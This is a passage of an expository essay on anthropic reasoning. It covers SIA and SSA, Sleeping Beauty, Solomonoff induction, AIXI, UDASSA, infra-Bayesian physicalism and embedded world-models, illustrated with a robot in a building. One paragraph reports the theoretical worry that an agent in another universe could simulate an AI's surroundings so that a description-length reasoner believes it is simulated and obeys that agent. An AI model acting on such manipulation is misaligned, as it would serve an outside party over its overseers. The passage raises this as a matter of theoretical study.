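The same factor looks much less attractive in cosmology. Suppose two theories explain the ordinary evidence equally well, but the first implies that the universe contains about ten trillion intelligent species and the second implies about ten. Under SIA, the first theory is a trillion times more probable. A philosopher who accepts SIA would still favor it after an experiment that seemed to refute it, because the chance that somebody botched or faked the experiment is surely greater than one in a trillion. Bostrom took this example as a refutation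 of SIA.

Neal's defense is to separate two versions of the story. In the first, the theories agree on the size of the universe but differ on how densely life occurs in it. A given region of space exists under both theories and is more likely to be inhabited if life is common, so the fact that our region is inhabited is evidence that life is common. This resembles the warehouse, where each robot existed under both plans but was more likely to get a room under the long one. In the second version, the theories differ on the size of the universe, so they don't share a common set of regions, and Neal thinks nothing clear follows. I find this persuasive for the first version, but it leaves SIA without support in the second, which is the one people find most troubling.

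In *Is Many Likelier than Few*, Ćirković reviews several arguments for SIA and finds them all flawed or inconclusive, but researchers still use it. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) starts from the conflict between SIA, which favors a universe crowded with civilizations, and our failure to detect any. It suggests that SIA's supporters need something that suppresses observers, and that SIA therefore tacitly supports the hypothesis of destructive "infections" that spread through the cosmos. Those who already doubt SIA could equally take the lack of detections as a reason to reject it.

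Brewer and colleagues propose a compromise that they call full indexical conditioning, a name they take from a passing remark of Neal's. The evidence is that a person with exactly these memories exists and that she is the one "selected" from all observers:

P(exists and selected) = P(exists) × P(selected | exists)

The first factor is the one in FNC, and the second resembles the one in SSA. In the building, the short plan gets a weight of ε × 1/2 and the long plan gets 3ε × 1/4, so the credence in the long plan is again 0.6.

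Their main application is to the question of how common life is. Suppose there are many suitable planets, and we begin with no idea of even the order of magnitude of the probability that life arises on any given one. They calculate that under FNC, a person could conclude with 99.9% confidence, merely from existing, that this probability is above one in a thousand. They regard this as another case of the presumptuous philosopher. With the selection factor, the person's existence supports only values high enough to make it reasonably likely that there is at least one observer somewhere.

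This approach brings back the Doomsday argument, because the selection factor is 1 divided by the number of humans, and Brewer and colleagues accept that result. Neal had objected that the last survivor of a catastrophe, applying the same reasoning to the past, would conclude that few people had ever lived. Brewer and colleagues answer that any statistical method misleads the few people who get unusual data. A person born in Monaco who knew nothing else about countries would likewise overestimate its population.

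They also claim that the reference class doesn't affect substantive conclusions, as long as it is large enough for the question. Their example is a woman born in Wales who wants to know how large Wales is compared with other countries. If she works with proportions instead of head counts, enlarging the class only multiplies the expression by another unknown proportion. This leaves her answer unchanged if that proportion is independent of what she is asking about. In the building it isn't independent, because the number of robots in the rooms affects their share of the total. The robots in the rooms should be a large enough class for a question about the rooms, but adding the hundred robots in the other town still moves the answer from 0.6 to 0.746. So I doubt that this solves the reference class problem.

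### Sleeping Beauty

Most philosophers learned of this disagreement from a puzzle Elga published in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this but cannot tell the wakings apart. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

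The argument for 1/2 starts from her credence on Sunday, which was 1/2 because the coin is fair. She knew she would wake up however the coin landed, so waking up gives her no evidence about it and no reason to change her credence.

The case for 1/3 starts from what she should think if the researchers then tell her that it is Monday. She would be guessing the result of a fair toss, so heads and tails should be equally likely. That makes "heads and Monday" as likely as "tails and Monday" when she wakes. By indifference, "tails and Monday" is as likely as "tails and Tuesday". All three possibilities are therefore equally likely when she wakes, and only one includes heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

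In 2001 Lewis defended a credence of 1/2 in heads. He accepted indifference and gave the two tails wakings 1/4 each. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out one of them, and her credence in heads rises to 2/3. Many people find it incredible that she should be so confident about a fair coin. Meacham avoids this with compartmentalized conditioning, which keeps her credence at 1/2 throughout because neither being awake nor its being Monday rules out heads or tails.

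| Position | Heads, on waking | Heads, after learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Meacham | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, also rejects both standard views. According to *Sleeping beauty should remain pure*, he counts five positions instead of three, because he treats a Beauty who knows it is Monday as in a different position from one who doesn't. Each can then have a credence of 1/2 in heads without contradicting the other. Neal objects that this relies on reference classes so narrow that they change when Beauty hears what day it is.

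Neal tests the answers by adding a Prince, who sleeps in the same room as Beauty and loses his memory in the same way. The researchers wake him on both days regardless of the coin. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake, he should clearly give heads 1/3, because she had a 1/2 chance of being awake under heads and was certain to be awake under tails. The two can talk, so they have the same information, and Beauty seems to have no reason to disagree with him. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) uses a similar visitor, who knows beforehand that Beauty wakes at least once and still gives heads 1/2. He moves to 1/3 only when he walks in and finds her awake.

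A defender of 1/2 can answer that the visitor learns something by finding Beauty awake, because he might have found her asleep. Beauty could not have found herself asleep, so she learns nothing from being awake. I think the dispute depends on whether this difference matters. Neal tries to show that it doesn't, using a case without memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have one child or two, each with a woman in a different port. If he is to have only one, a book he hasn't yet read determines which woman will be the mother. You are his child, and you know all this except what the book contains. Your mother should give 1/3 to your being his only child, because the single child might have been the other woman's. It would be strange for you to disagree with her, even though you could never have found yourself unborn.

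The Prince also raises a problem for SSA, because its answer depends on the reference class. If Beauty's reference class contains only her own wakings, SSA gives 1/2. If it also contains the Prince's, SSA gives 2/5, and if it contains all human wakings, very nearly 1/3. So an answer of 1/3 does not by itself favor SIA over SSA, since SSA with a broad class gives almost the same answer.

In *Too clever by halving* (2024), Button, Rothschild and Spectre argue against every version of the answer 1/2. They add a second coin, which determines whether the single waking under heads is on Monday or Tuesday. Tails now has a probability of 1/2, "heads and Monday" 1/4, and "heads and Tuesday" 1/4. If Beauty learns that it is Monday, she can rule out "heads and Tuesday", which leaves heads with a probability of 1/3. If she learns that it is Tuesday, heads also has a probability of 1/3. She knows that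 it is Monday or Tuesday, so it seems she should give heads 1/3 before anyone tells her the day. The second coin only varies the day of a waking, so those who answered 1/2 in the original puzzle have no obvious reason to answer differently here.

Defenders of compartmentalized conditioning must say that Beauty should have a credence of 1/2 while knowing that either possible answer to "What day is it?" would move her to 1/3. They also face a problem with irrelevant information. Suppose Beauty is awake on both days and there are two numbered coins, each tossed twice. If a coin's first toss is heads, a screen displays its number on only one of the days, chosen by the second toss. If the first toss is tails, the number never appears. Beauty looks at the screen and sees no numbers. This rules out only the worlds in which one coin's number appears on Monday and the other's on Tuesday, which have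 a total probability of 2/16. Of the remaining 14/16, coin 1 landed heads first in 6/16, so her credence in heads for coin 1 is 6/14 = 3/7. If she had seen only coin 2's number, the same rule would have given 1/3. Button and colleagues call this absurd, since the coins are independent and coin 2 should give her no evidence about coin 1. The robots' stored coin tosses moved the credence in the long plan from 0.5 toward 0.75 through the same effect.

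I think these arguments make 1/3 the better answer. Others, such as Abramowitz (2025) in *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, argue for 1/3 from bets, but betting odds can differ from credences when one outcome makes a person bet twice.

### When "it is Monday" stops being true

The argument that Beauty learns nothing, and so should not change her mind, assumes that she updates by ordinary conditionalization. But she can't, and neither could the professor waiting for noon. On Sunday she gives a credence of 0 to its being Monday or Tuesday. When she wakes, those are the only positions she has to consider, and conditionalization cannot raise a credence of 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Richard Jeffrey's generalization of conditionalization, which allows for uncertain evidence, fails here too.

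One repair is for the thinker to keep a fixed set of hypothetical priors, the credences she ought to have with no evidence, and to condition them on everything she knows each time she updates. A position she ruled out earlier can then regain credence. Meacham calls this centered conditionalization when the priors cover centered worlds, and he thinks Elga and Lewis both need something like it. However, the rule doesn't connect one moment with the next. Suppose someone watching a clock gives two worlds, A and B, equal credence at 9:00. The rule doesn't require her priors for A at 9:01 and B at 9:01 to be equal, so a minute later she might be almost certain of A merely because a minute has passed. To prevent this, users of the rule have to add a continuity principle that links each position with its successor.

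This is Meacham's best argument for compartmentalized conditioning. Under that rule, a world's credence depends on the prior of the whole world, which never changes, so A and B stay equal until evidence rules one of them out. Only the division of credence among positions within a world can drift.

Continuity principles run into difficulties when positions multiply. After someone makes a duplicate of you, it isn't obvious whether the duplicate's position should inherit any credence from yours. Meacham shows that Elga's and Lewis's answers correspond to different continuity principles. Lewis's has the strange result that if scientists keep creating brains like yours and destroying them half a second later, your credence that they are doing so should fall toward 0, even if you are watching them do it.

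Other repairs carry credences forward from the previous moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts them into three families. Recentering shifts a belief's content to fit the new time, so that Thursday's credence in "it rained yesterday" equals Wednesday's credence in "it is raining today". Namjoong Kim proposed a rule of this kind. Decentering, which includes compartmentalized conditioning, passes on only beliefs about the world, such as "it rains on Wednesday", and works out beliefs about position from them. Michael Titelbaum's restriction approach passes on any belief if the earlier and later selves are both certain that its truth value has not changed in between.

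Not everyone thinks a repair is necessary. *Person moments make sense of anthropics* maintains that conditioning on one's evidence is enough, at least in the usual examples. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, suggests that cases such as Sleeping Beauty mix self-location with separate problems, which are better solved one at a time. Memory loss is an obvious candidate, since it causes trouble for conditionalization even when the forgotten facts are unrelated to position.

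Recentering is straightforward for a single robot that walks along the row and counts its steps. If it had credence 0.2 that it was in room 2 and has moved one room to the right, it now has credence 0.2 that it is in room 3, and it can then condition on the color of the new door. Recentering is difficult when one earlier position has several successors and the robot cannot tell which of them it is in.

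## How many bits it takes to say where the agent is

Description length can be used to compare positions in different worlds and to set starting credences for the worlds themselves, neither of which the indifference principle does. A computer program that describes a world and a position in it has a definite length in bits, and shorter programs can get higher probabilities.

The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method for predicting a stream of observations coded as 0s and 1s. Solomonoff induction considers every program for a universal computer, meaning one that can carry out any computation, and gives each program a weight:

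weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

A program's weight is the probability of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The code has to ensure that no program is the beginning of another, so that the weights total at most 1. Every extra bit halves the weight, so a program 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight. The method discards programs whose output conflicts with the observations so far. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then the share of the remaining weight held by programs that print a 1 next.

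If the best rule for a stream takes 1,000 bits to write, about 1,000 bits of evidence are enough for the method to rank it first, whatever the rule is. No computer can carry out the method, because it would have to know what every program eventually prints. Researchers therefore use it as an ideal to compare real methods with.

The method requires only that a program print the right observations, so it doesn't specify where the agent is. One program might simulate a building with a robot in room 2 and print what that robot's camera records. Another might simulate a robot in room 4, and a third might produce the same images by a shortcut that simulates no building. If their outputs match, all three make the same predictions, so a learner could predict its camera images perfectly without having any estimate of which room it is in.

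AIXI adds actions to this scheme. In each cycle it receives an observation and a reward, drops the programs that predicted something else, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward. Its programs take AIXI's actions as input and return observations and rewards, so AIXI is never part of what they describe. If it sees an anvil about to fall on its own computer, it can only predict what it will see after the impact, because every program it considers goes on printing observations forever. Adding programs that stop doesn't help much, because an instruction to stop makes a program longer, and no past observation favors it, since AIXI's observations have never stopped.

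### A law and a pointer

Hutter (2009), who invented AIXI, addresses the observer's location directly in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*. He begins with theories that describe everything but predict nothing. One example is the sequence made by writing the counting numbers in binary and joining them together, so that 1, 10, 11, 100, 101 becomes 11011100101, and so on forever. Every finite string of bits appears somewhere in this sequence, including the whole history of our universe if it can be recorded as a finite string. A program of a few lines would then describe a world that contains everything that ever happens to us. But nobody could use it to predict anything without knowing where in the sequence our universe is, and specifying that position takes about as many bits as writing out the universe.

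Hutter's remedy is to count those bits as well and prefer the theory with the smallest total:

total length = length of the law + length of the pointer to the observer

Suppose the world is a string of 1,000 bits. One theory says that all 1,000-bit strings exist. It takes very few bits to write down, but pointing to the right string takes another 1,000. A rival theory has a 200-bit law and needs a 20-bit pointer. The rival takes 220 bits in total, while the first theory takes more than 1,000, so the rival gets over 2⁷⁸⁰ times the weight.

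A less extreme theory holds that every computable universe exists. Its pointer has to include the program that generates our universe, and that program is an ordinary theory of physics. The theory and its pointer together are therefore always slightly longer than the ordinary theory alone.

Pointers within our universe take comparatively few bits. Hutter estimates very roughly that 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes log₂(3 × 10²²) ≈ 75 bits. Picking out the Earth among eight planets takes 3 more, and one person among 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a straightforward program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest one might be a tenth of that. An astronomer who replaces a universe centered on herself with one containing 10²² stars therefore gets a shorter total description if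 the change saves more than 111 bits elsewhere.

Copernicus's theory was simpler than the old one, though at first it did not predict the planets any better. With the Sun at the center, the planets' motions take fewer bits to describe, but the theory needs extra bits to convert those motions into what an observer on a moving Earth sees. If the two theories fit the data equally well, the heliocentric one is preferable when it saves more bits on the motions than the conversion adds.

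Hutter justifies favoring short programs with an argument about where the agent is. The argument assumes that all computable universes exist, and that the agent is equally likely to be in the universe of any program of up to L bits. Adding bits to the end of a program doesn't change what it does if the computer never reads them. A program of l bits has about 2^(L−l) padded versions, so a program 10 bits shorter than another has about a thousand times as many. The agent is therefore most likely to be in a universe that a short program can generate. This resembles the self-sampling assumption, but it samples from all universes and locations, including lifeless ones, so it needs no reference class of observers. Anyone who doubts that all computable universes exist needs a different reason to trust short programs.

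### The building in bits

Suppose the two floor plans have equally long descriptions and so have equal weight. Pointing to one of the short plan's two rooms takes 1 bit, and pointing to one of the long plan's four rooms takes 2 bits. Each room therefore gets a weight of 1/2 in the short plan and 1/4 in the long plan. When the robot sees a blue door, one room of the short plan and three rooms of the long plan remain, with total weights of 0.5 and 0.75. The credence in the long plan is 0.75 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6.

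A pointer to one of N positions with equally long descriptions takes log₂ N bits, so its weight is 1/N, the probability of picking that position at random. A robot placed in one of N rooms at random should also assign each room a probability of 1/N.

To get 0.6, the robot has to add up the weights of all the descriptions that fit. The shortest one is the short plan with a pointer to its first room. A robot that followed Hutter's selection rule and kept only the shortest description would choose the short plan, although the long plan is more probable. Hutter also mentions keeping every theory that fits and weighting each by its length instead.

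### Cai's colored tiles

A pointer to a room still doesn't tell the robot what it should see. The floor plan contains doors, and the robot's camera delivers numbers. The robot also needs a bridge hypothesis, which is a hypothesis about how events in the modeled world correspond to its own observations. The total then has three parts:

total length = length of the world + length of the position + length of the bridge

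Hutter combines the last two in a single program that extracts an observer's data from a universe. Separating them shows a trade-off. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a post about the foundations of machine reasoning, illustrates this trade-off with an imaginary agent called Cai.

Cai sees groups of four colors, each cyan (C), yellow (Y) or magenta (M). So far it has seen CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, and it has to predict the next group. Cai assumes that its world is a grid of nine tiles, each black, white or gray, and that Cai is the black tile in the center. It also assumes that the four colors in each group come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It still has to work out how the tiles change and how their shades correspond to the colors.

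The third group is the hard part because the northern tile, otherwise always yellow, is cyan. Under Hypothesis A, black tiles always look cyan, white ones yellow and gray ones magenta, so the northern tile must have turned from white to black and back again. This requires fairly complicated physics. Neighboring gray and white tiles normally swap shades, but a white tile between a white and a gray one turns black, and a black tile between two white ones turns white unless it touches a third white tile.

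Under Hypothesis B, the only change that ever happens is that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades. The northern tile was briefly gray, and it looked cyan because Cai perceives gray tiles to the north as cyan. B has simpler physics and a more complex bridge. Both hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen, but they predict different colors later.

Cai would prefer B if it counted only the length of the physics, and A if it counted only the length of the bridge. Ignoring either length would allow absurd theories. If the bridge's length didn't count, the universe could be a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complex experience. If only the simplest bridges were allowed, Cai would have to conclude that the world consists of objects shaped just like its own experiences. Adding the two lengths counts against both extremes, because both specify the agent's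 experiences piece by piece, either in the bridge or in the world, when a law could have compressed them.

The designers don't know for certain how the agent's perceptions arise from physics, and the agent's hardware may change, so they can't safely avoid the problem by building in one bridge and making it certain. People had to learn their own bridge. Aristotle thought the brain cooled the blood, and people needed microscopes to discover that the brain was made of cells that might process information. A robot that gets a new camera likewise has to be able to revise its beliefs about what its pixel values mean.

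A realistic bridge needs more than Hutter's 111 bits, which only point to a person, because it also has to translate quantum fields into the pixel values of a camera. Kosoy and Appel write in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* that this translation probably takes more bits than the laws of physics. If so, the bridge would make up most of the length of a usable hypothesis, and it would be odd to justify a preference for short hypotheses by the simplicity of physics.

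Solomonoff induction needs only a few thousand bits of evidence to make up for a few thousand extra bits of description, but Kosoy and Appel argue that practical learners can be far slower. Suppose an agent must guess a password and is rewarded only if every digit is correct. Each extra digit adds little to the description of the password but multiplies the number of passwords to try by ten.

### A prior over moments of experience

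UDASSA ("universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption") applies description length to the question of which observer one is, and when. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) described the idea on a mailing list about the theory that everything possible exists. The universal distribution is Solomonoff's prior. It assigns each string of bits a measure, the probability that a universal computer running a random program prints that string. This is roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that prints the string.

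Finney applies this to observer-moments, which are stretches of experience too short to contain any noticeable change. He treats an observer-moment as a pattern of information that has a measure, and proposes that we should expect to find ourselves in observer-moments with high measure. According to his *Summary of UDASSA*, most of the measure of observers like us probably comes from two-part programs, in which one part (the law) generates a universe and the other (the pointer) selects the observer. Each additional copy of an observer-moment adds to its measure.

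One advantage of UDASSA is that it can handle infinite worlds. If a world contains infinitely many identical robots, a robot can't assign the same positive credence to being each one, because the total would be infinite. Weights that fall as the pointers get longer can total 1. Some supporters also hope that Boltzmann brains will get little weight, since it should take a very long pointer to locate one in an enormous expanse of space. But there may be so many that their combined weight is still large.

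The weights depend on the language the programs are written in, and this is a serious problem even in the building. Suppose again that every room contains a copy of the robot and that one copy sees a blue door. The programmer could make the room numbers just long enough for each plan, or use two-bit room numbers in every plan. The programmer could also give shorter numbers to rooms at one end of the long plan, for example 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits for its four rooms.

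| Pointers | Weights, short : long | Credence in the long plan | Credence in room 1 if the plan is long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit for the short plan, 2 for the long | 0.5 : 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 2 bits for both plans | 0.25 : 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 1 bit for the short plan; 1, 2, 3, 3 for the long, from room 1 | 0.5 : 0.875 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 1 bit for the short plan; 1, 2, 3, 3 for the long, from room 4 | 0.5 : 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.17 |

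The first two rows give the same answers as SSA and SSA with SIA. Measuring description length therefore does not settle the dispute between them, because the same dispute arises over how to number the rooms.

The choice of language can change the weights only by a limited factor. A universal computer can run programs written for another one if it first reads a translator, and a translator of c bits changes the weights by a factor of at most 2ᶜ. LessWrong's *UDASSA* similarly claims that the likelihood ratio between a rival sampling assumption and UDASSA has a bound that depends only on how complicated the rival is. When an agent predicts a long stream, evidence eventually outweighs any constant factor. But the robots in identical rooms get no evidence about their position until they leave, and a translator of 10 bits allows a factor of about a thousand, which is more than enough to turn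 any answer in the table into any other.

Even after the language is fixed, some positions get more weight merely because they take fewer bits to describe. Imagine a million identical people in identical rooms, numbered on the outside. Pointing to room 1 takes fewer bits than pointing to room 739,216, so each person should think they are more likely to be in room 1. Yet the people are equally real and have the same experiences, and it is hard to see why the length of the number outside their door should matter. Similarly, someone next to the tallest building in the world might get more weight than someone next to an ordinary one.

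With the third row's numbering, a robot that knew the plan was long would give room 1 a credence of 4/7 and accept an even-odds bet that it was there. If all three robots behind blue doors did this, one would win and two would lose. Some positions must get more weight than others when there are infinitely many, but that is no reason to treat three identical rooms unequally.

Kosoy and Appel add that a powerful agent in another universe could exploit the preference for positions that take few bits to specify in order to influence an AI system in ours. It could simulate the system's surroundings and arrange the simulation so that its data can be located with especially few bits. A system that reasoned by description length might then become almost certain that it was in the simulation and do what the other agent wanted. The system would have to understand the other agent's motives in some detail,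 so the worry applies to very capable reasoners.

Nobody knows what the shortest programs for an observer-moment look like, either. They might not divide into a universe and a pointer, for instance if a program could save bits by using part of the universe's description as the pointer. Finney acknowledges that UDASSA also has a problem with the passage of time, because it assigns a measure to each moment but doesn't determine which later moments belong to the same person. A robot about to copy itself could use the theory to weight all the copies' experiences, but not to work out which of them to expect.

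### Looking for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism removes the pointer and the bridge from the hypothesis. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explains that the agent considers a description of the universe from the outside and looks for places where its own source code is running. The agent should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

She illustrates the motive with an example in which someone throws a towel over a robot's camera and all the pixels go black. A learner such as AIXI might take seriously the hypothesis that physics is normal until all the pixels go black and then a constant of nature changes. "All the pixels are black" is a very short description in the language of the learner's observations. If the exception added only 10 bits, the hypothesis would have about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, which is far too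 much. Described from the outside, the same event involves one particular camera on one particular planet, so a law that made an exception for it would be extremely long.

A hypothesis in this theory is a joint belief about the state of the physical universe and the output of every program. The two are connected wherever something physical depends on a computation. For example, if a computer runs a program and displays the result, the number on the screen has to match the program's output.

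This connection provides a test of whether a universe runs a given program. The test compares what the physical universe would be like if the program output 0 with what it would be like if the program output 1. If the two cases have no physical state in common, the universe certainly runs the program. If they look the same, there is no sign that it does. If they partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that it does. Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform extends this test to all programs at once. It starts from the joint belief about physics and outputs and adds a variable for the set of facts about outputs that the physical universe encodes.

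The robot's code might take "blue door" as input and return "left" or "right". The building runs the code on that input when it would contain a robot turning left if the code returned "left", and a robot turning right if the code returned "right". In that case, the hypothesis predicts that the robot will see a blue door.

The number of copies makes no difference. Kosoy thinks this number isn't well defined, because it is unclear how many copies of a program are running on a computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. If there is a robot in every room, the code runs on "blue door" under both plans, so seeing blue should favor neither. This agrees with the 0.5 of compartmentalized conditioning, although the agent chooses a whole policy in advance and does not update its credences in the usual way.

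The "infra-Bayesian" part is essential. In the simplest case, an infra-Bayesian belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a single distribution, and the bridge transform then reportedly degenerates, so that more or less every program counts as running. This happens because the transform treats a program as possibly not running only if replacing its output can give a distribution that the hypothesis still allows. Suppose a Bayesian gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of 1/2 each. Replacing every 0 with a 1 gives a different distribution, which the hypothesis excludes, so the program counts as running even if nothing physical depends on it. A set of distributions can leave the output open, so the replacement may stay within the set, and the program need not count as running.

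The theory's main drawback is what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, which she considers the weirdest and most controversial part of the theory. The agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that one isn't, because a more detailed description of physics might reveal it. Since the agent prepares for the worst case, it cannot usefully want a program not to run. It might value a program that amounts to a happy person, but it couldn't also want to prevent one that amounts to a suffering person. Most people want both, so this is a strong objection to the theory as a model of how to act. When Kosoy and Appel published the theory, they also had not yet proved that their agents learn faster than those that need bridge hypotheses. The agent still needs bits to locate itself, because it must know its own source code, but these bits are the same for every hypothesis and so don't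 favor one universe over another.

### Predicting one's own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* keeps Solomonoff's prior, but each program describes a "universe" that includes the agent's own behavior along with everything the agent interacts with. The agent predicts its next action as well as its next observation, and after acting it updates on what it did. AIXI treats its actions as inputs it chooses, so its choices give it no evidence about the world. An embedded robot that notices it usually turns left can raise its credence in universes where robots of its type turn left, and use this to predict what a nearby robot of the same type will do.

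The prior supports such inferences because similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than unrelated ones. If a universe contains two robots running unrelated programs of 1,000 bits each, describing their programs takes about 2,000 bits, but if both run the same program, the description can reuse it and takes little more than 1,000.

These agents also avoid AIXI's difficulty with worlds that contain another AIXI. Bayesian predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition that game theorists call a grain of truth. The paper meets this condition with reflective oracles, idealized devices that answer questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program tries to do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the oracle can avoid a contradiction by answering at random. With the oracle, the agents can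 consider universes that contain agents like themselves and form consistent predictions about one another. No physical computer could implement such an oracle, so the result is about ideal agents.

The robot can use this theory to learn what it tends to do and which other agents resemble it, but its hypotheses still have to generate one agent's stream of actions and observations. A program that describes the building from the outside would therefore also have to identify the robot and specify how the description relates to its camera and motors. The bits needed to do this would still count toward the program's length.

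## Attaching observations to a compressed model of the world

A pointer's length in bits measures how much information is needed to specify a position, but not what the pointer looks like inside the agent's world-model or how the agent finds the right one. For an agent in a building, a room number is enough because the floor plan lists every room.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of embedded agents, uses the term "indexing problem" for the general task of working out which part of a model new data belong to. He imagines someone who has a model of a system and hires an investigator to study the system. The investigator reports that "X = 2", but the two evidently use different names, so X could be any of the model's variables or something the model leaves out.

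People usually attach observations to a model by agreeing on names, but names can mislead. A programmer may assume that a field called "date" contains the day someone signed a document, when it contains the day of delivery. A social scientist's "empathy" may be a weighted sum of questionnaire answers that doesn't match anyone else's idea of empathy. A remedy that takes more work is to ignore the names and model how the data came about, for instance by reading the code that fills in the date.

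The problem would exist even without other people. The last person on Earth might find a photograph and wonder what place it shows, or smell oranges, see none, and wonder where the smell is coming from. A lost person who comes to a distinctive building has to work out where this view belongs on their mental map. "Where am I?" is therefore an indexing problem about one's present observations.

### A model too large to write out

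A causal model in the standard format, associated with Judea Pearl, is a graph of variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects. Each variable also has a rule that determines its value, or the probabilities of its possible values, from the values of its direct causes. If an agent had such a graph of its whole world, it could easily record its observations in a table with a row for each variable. But an embedded agent doesn't have enough space to store even a list of the variables.

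Wentworth suggests storing the graph the way programmers store a long computation. A ten-line program can run for a billion steps because the computer reuses the same lines. *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* starts with a tiny model in which x = 4, constant = 3, linear = 2x + constant, and result = x² + linear, so linear is 11 and result is 27. An operator called "do" produces a copy of the model with some of the values changed. In a copy with x = 2, linear is 7 and result is 11. The operator can override any variable, so setting linear to 0 in a copy of the original model makes result 16. In Pearl's theory this is an intervention, which sets a variable by force and leaves the other rules alone.

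Models can use copies of other models too. Wentworth takes a description of one kind of logic gate, including its noisy voltages, and builds another kind of gate from copies of it. With these he models a circuit that adds one column of a binary sum, and he chains such circuits together into a 32-bit adder. The result is an ordinary causal model with a great many variables, but nobody has to write them all out. An agent could do the same with cars. It would store one template and represent a Corvette with a flat tire as a copy with changes. (As a commenter pointed out, probabilistic programming languages already work along these lines.)

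A model can even contain copies of itself. Wentworth's example is the factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n:

factorial(0) = 1

factorial(n) = n × factorial(n − 1), for n > 0

To calculate factorial(3), the program calls itself with 2, then 1, then 0. The four calls, from first to last, return 6, 2, 1 and 1. Written out in full, a causal model of the calculation has four nearly identical blocks of variables, one for each call. For n = 1,000, it has 1,001 blocks. The compressed model has one block and an instruction to copy it with n reduced by 1. A run's trace is the full record of every variable in every block.

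A robot could store its building this way, with one template for a room and a call to the next room. If a short rule gives the colors of the doors, a row of a million rooms would take hardly more memory than a row of four.

In *From Programs to Causal Models*, Icard works out the mathematics of this approach. His programs operate on infinitely many variables, and an intervention holds some of them fixed for the whole run. He proves that any causal graph whose arrows a computer could list one after another is the graph of some program. A search through possible interventions will eventually find an arrow between two variables if there is one, but no general method can confirm that there is none. An agent that stores its world as a program may therefore be unable to find out what a given variable depends on.

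One of Icard's examples is a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts one unit ahead and moves one unit per step. At each step the hare has a probability of 1/4 of jumping forward by 1 to 7 units, and the race ends when it catches up. The number of variables depends on how long the race lasts, which nobody knows beforehand. Suppose an observer sees the hare at 0, 1, 1 and 4, which puts it level with the tortoise at time 3. If the hare had stayed put on the first step and its other jumps were unchanged, it would have been at 3 and the tortoise at 4. Its probability of catching up on the next step would then have been 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

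The calculation works because each observation comes with a time. "The hare is at 1" is true at time 1 and at time 2, so an observer who had lost track of time would not know which variable to attach it to. Icard's method for learning from observations uses a program that checks whether certain variables have the observed values. Whoever writes that program must already know which variable each observation belongs to.

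An embedded agent's world contains another sort of near-duplicate, the agent's own prediction of the future. The agent acts on this prediction and so helps to bring about what happens. On AXRP's *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant describes the agent's model as an abstract version of the actual future, and he thinks that Pearl's framework has trouble with pairs made up of a thing and its abstraction. For example, an intervention should be able to set a thermometer reading and the summary "warm or cold" separately, but nobody can set the reading to 40 degrees and the summary to "cold".

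### A breakpoint between ten and twenty calls deep

Suppose a programmer has the compressed model of the factorial program but doesn't know what n is. The programmer steps through a run with a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its variables, and sees that factorial(n − 1) in the second block from the top equals 7. No factorial equals 7, so something must be wrong with the program or the model of it. Wentworth sets aside how to update the model and asks how to store the observation at all. Every block has variables with the same names, so a name alone doesn't identify the variable observed, and a table with a row for every variable would require the whole trace.

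If the programmer knows which block an observation belongs to, *Trace*, a data structure Wentworth designed for such models, offers a reasonable solution. It identifies a variable by its name and its context, the block where the variable appears. The context can be an instruction, such as "the top block, copied with n reduced by 1", so a pointer can consist of directions from the top. The computer constructs the block only when someone asks for a value in it. Directions to the twentieth block take little more space than directions to the second.

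Now suppose the programmer has lost count and knows only that the call is between ten and twenty deep. Wentworth calls this indexical uncertainty because the programmer is unsure of the index. The programmer could know n, and therefore everything in the trace, and still not know which block is on the screen.

His tentative answer is to write equations between nested data structures, which he had already used to convert records from one format to another. For example, the records might show that John has lived in California and Connecticut, and Allan in California and Washington. The programmer writes a template of the same shape, with the unknowns "name" and "state" in place of the data, and sets it equal to the records. The equation has four solutions, one for each recorded pair of a person and a state, and substituting them into a different template gives a list of residents by state. For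 a world-model, the left side would be the compressed model, and the right side would be a structure of similar shape that contains the observations and is otherwise blank. The notation would also need instructions for moving through the model, such as "follow this recursive call two times".

Wentworth had no complete answer when he wrote this. He thought the main remaining job was to find a clean set of these instructions, but the programmer also needs a way to assign probabilities. An equation with eleven solutions gives the programmer eleven places to consider, but not how likely each one is. Wentworth also left open how an agent could learn a compressed model, since the usual methods for learning causal graphs don't take advantage of repeated parts.

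### Which call returned 120?

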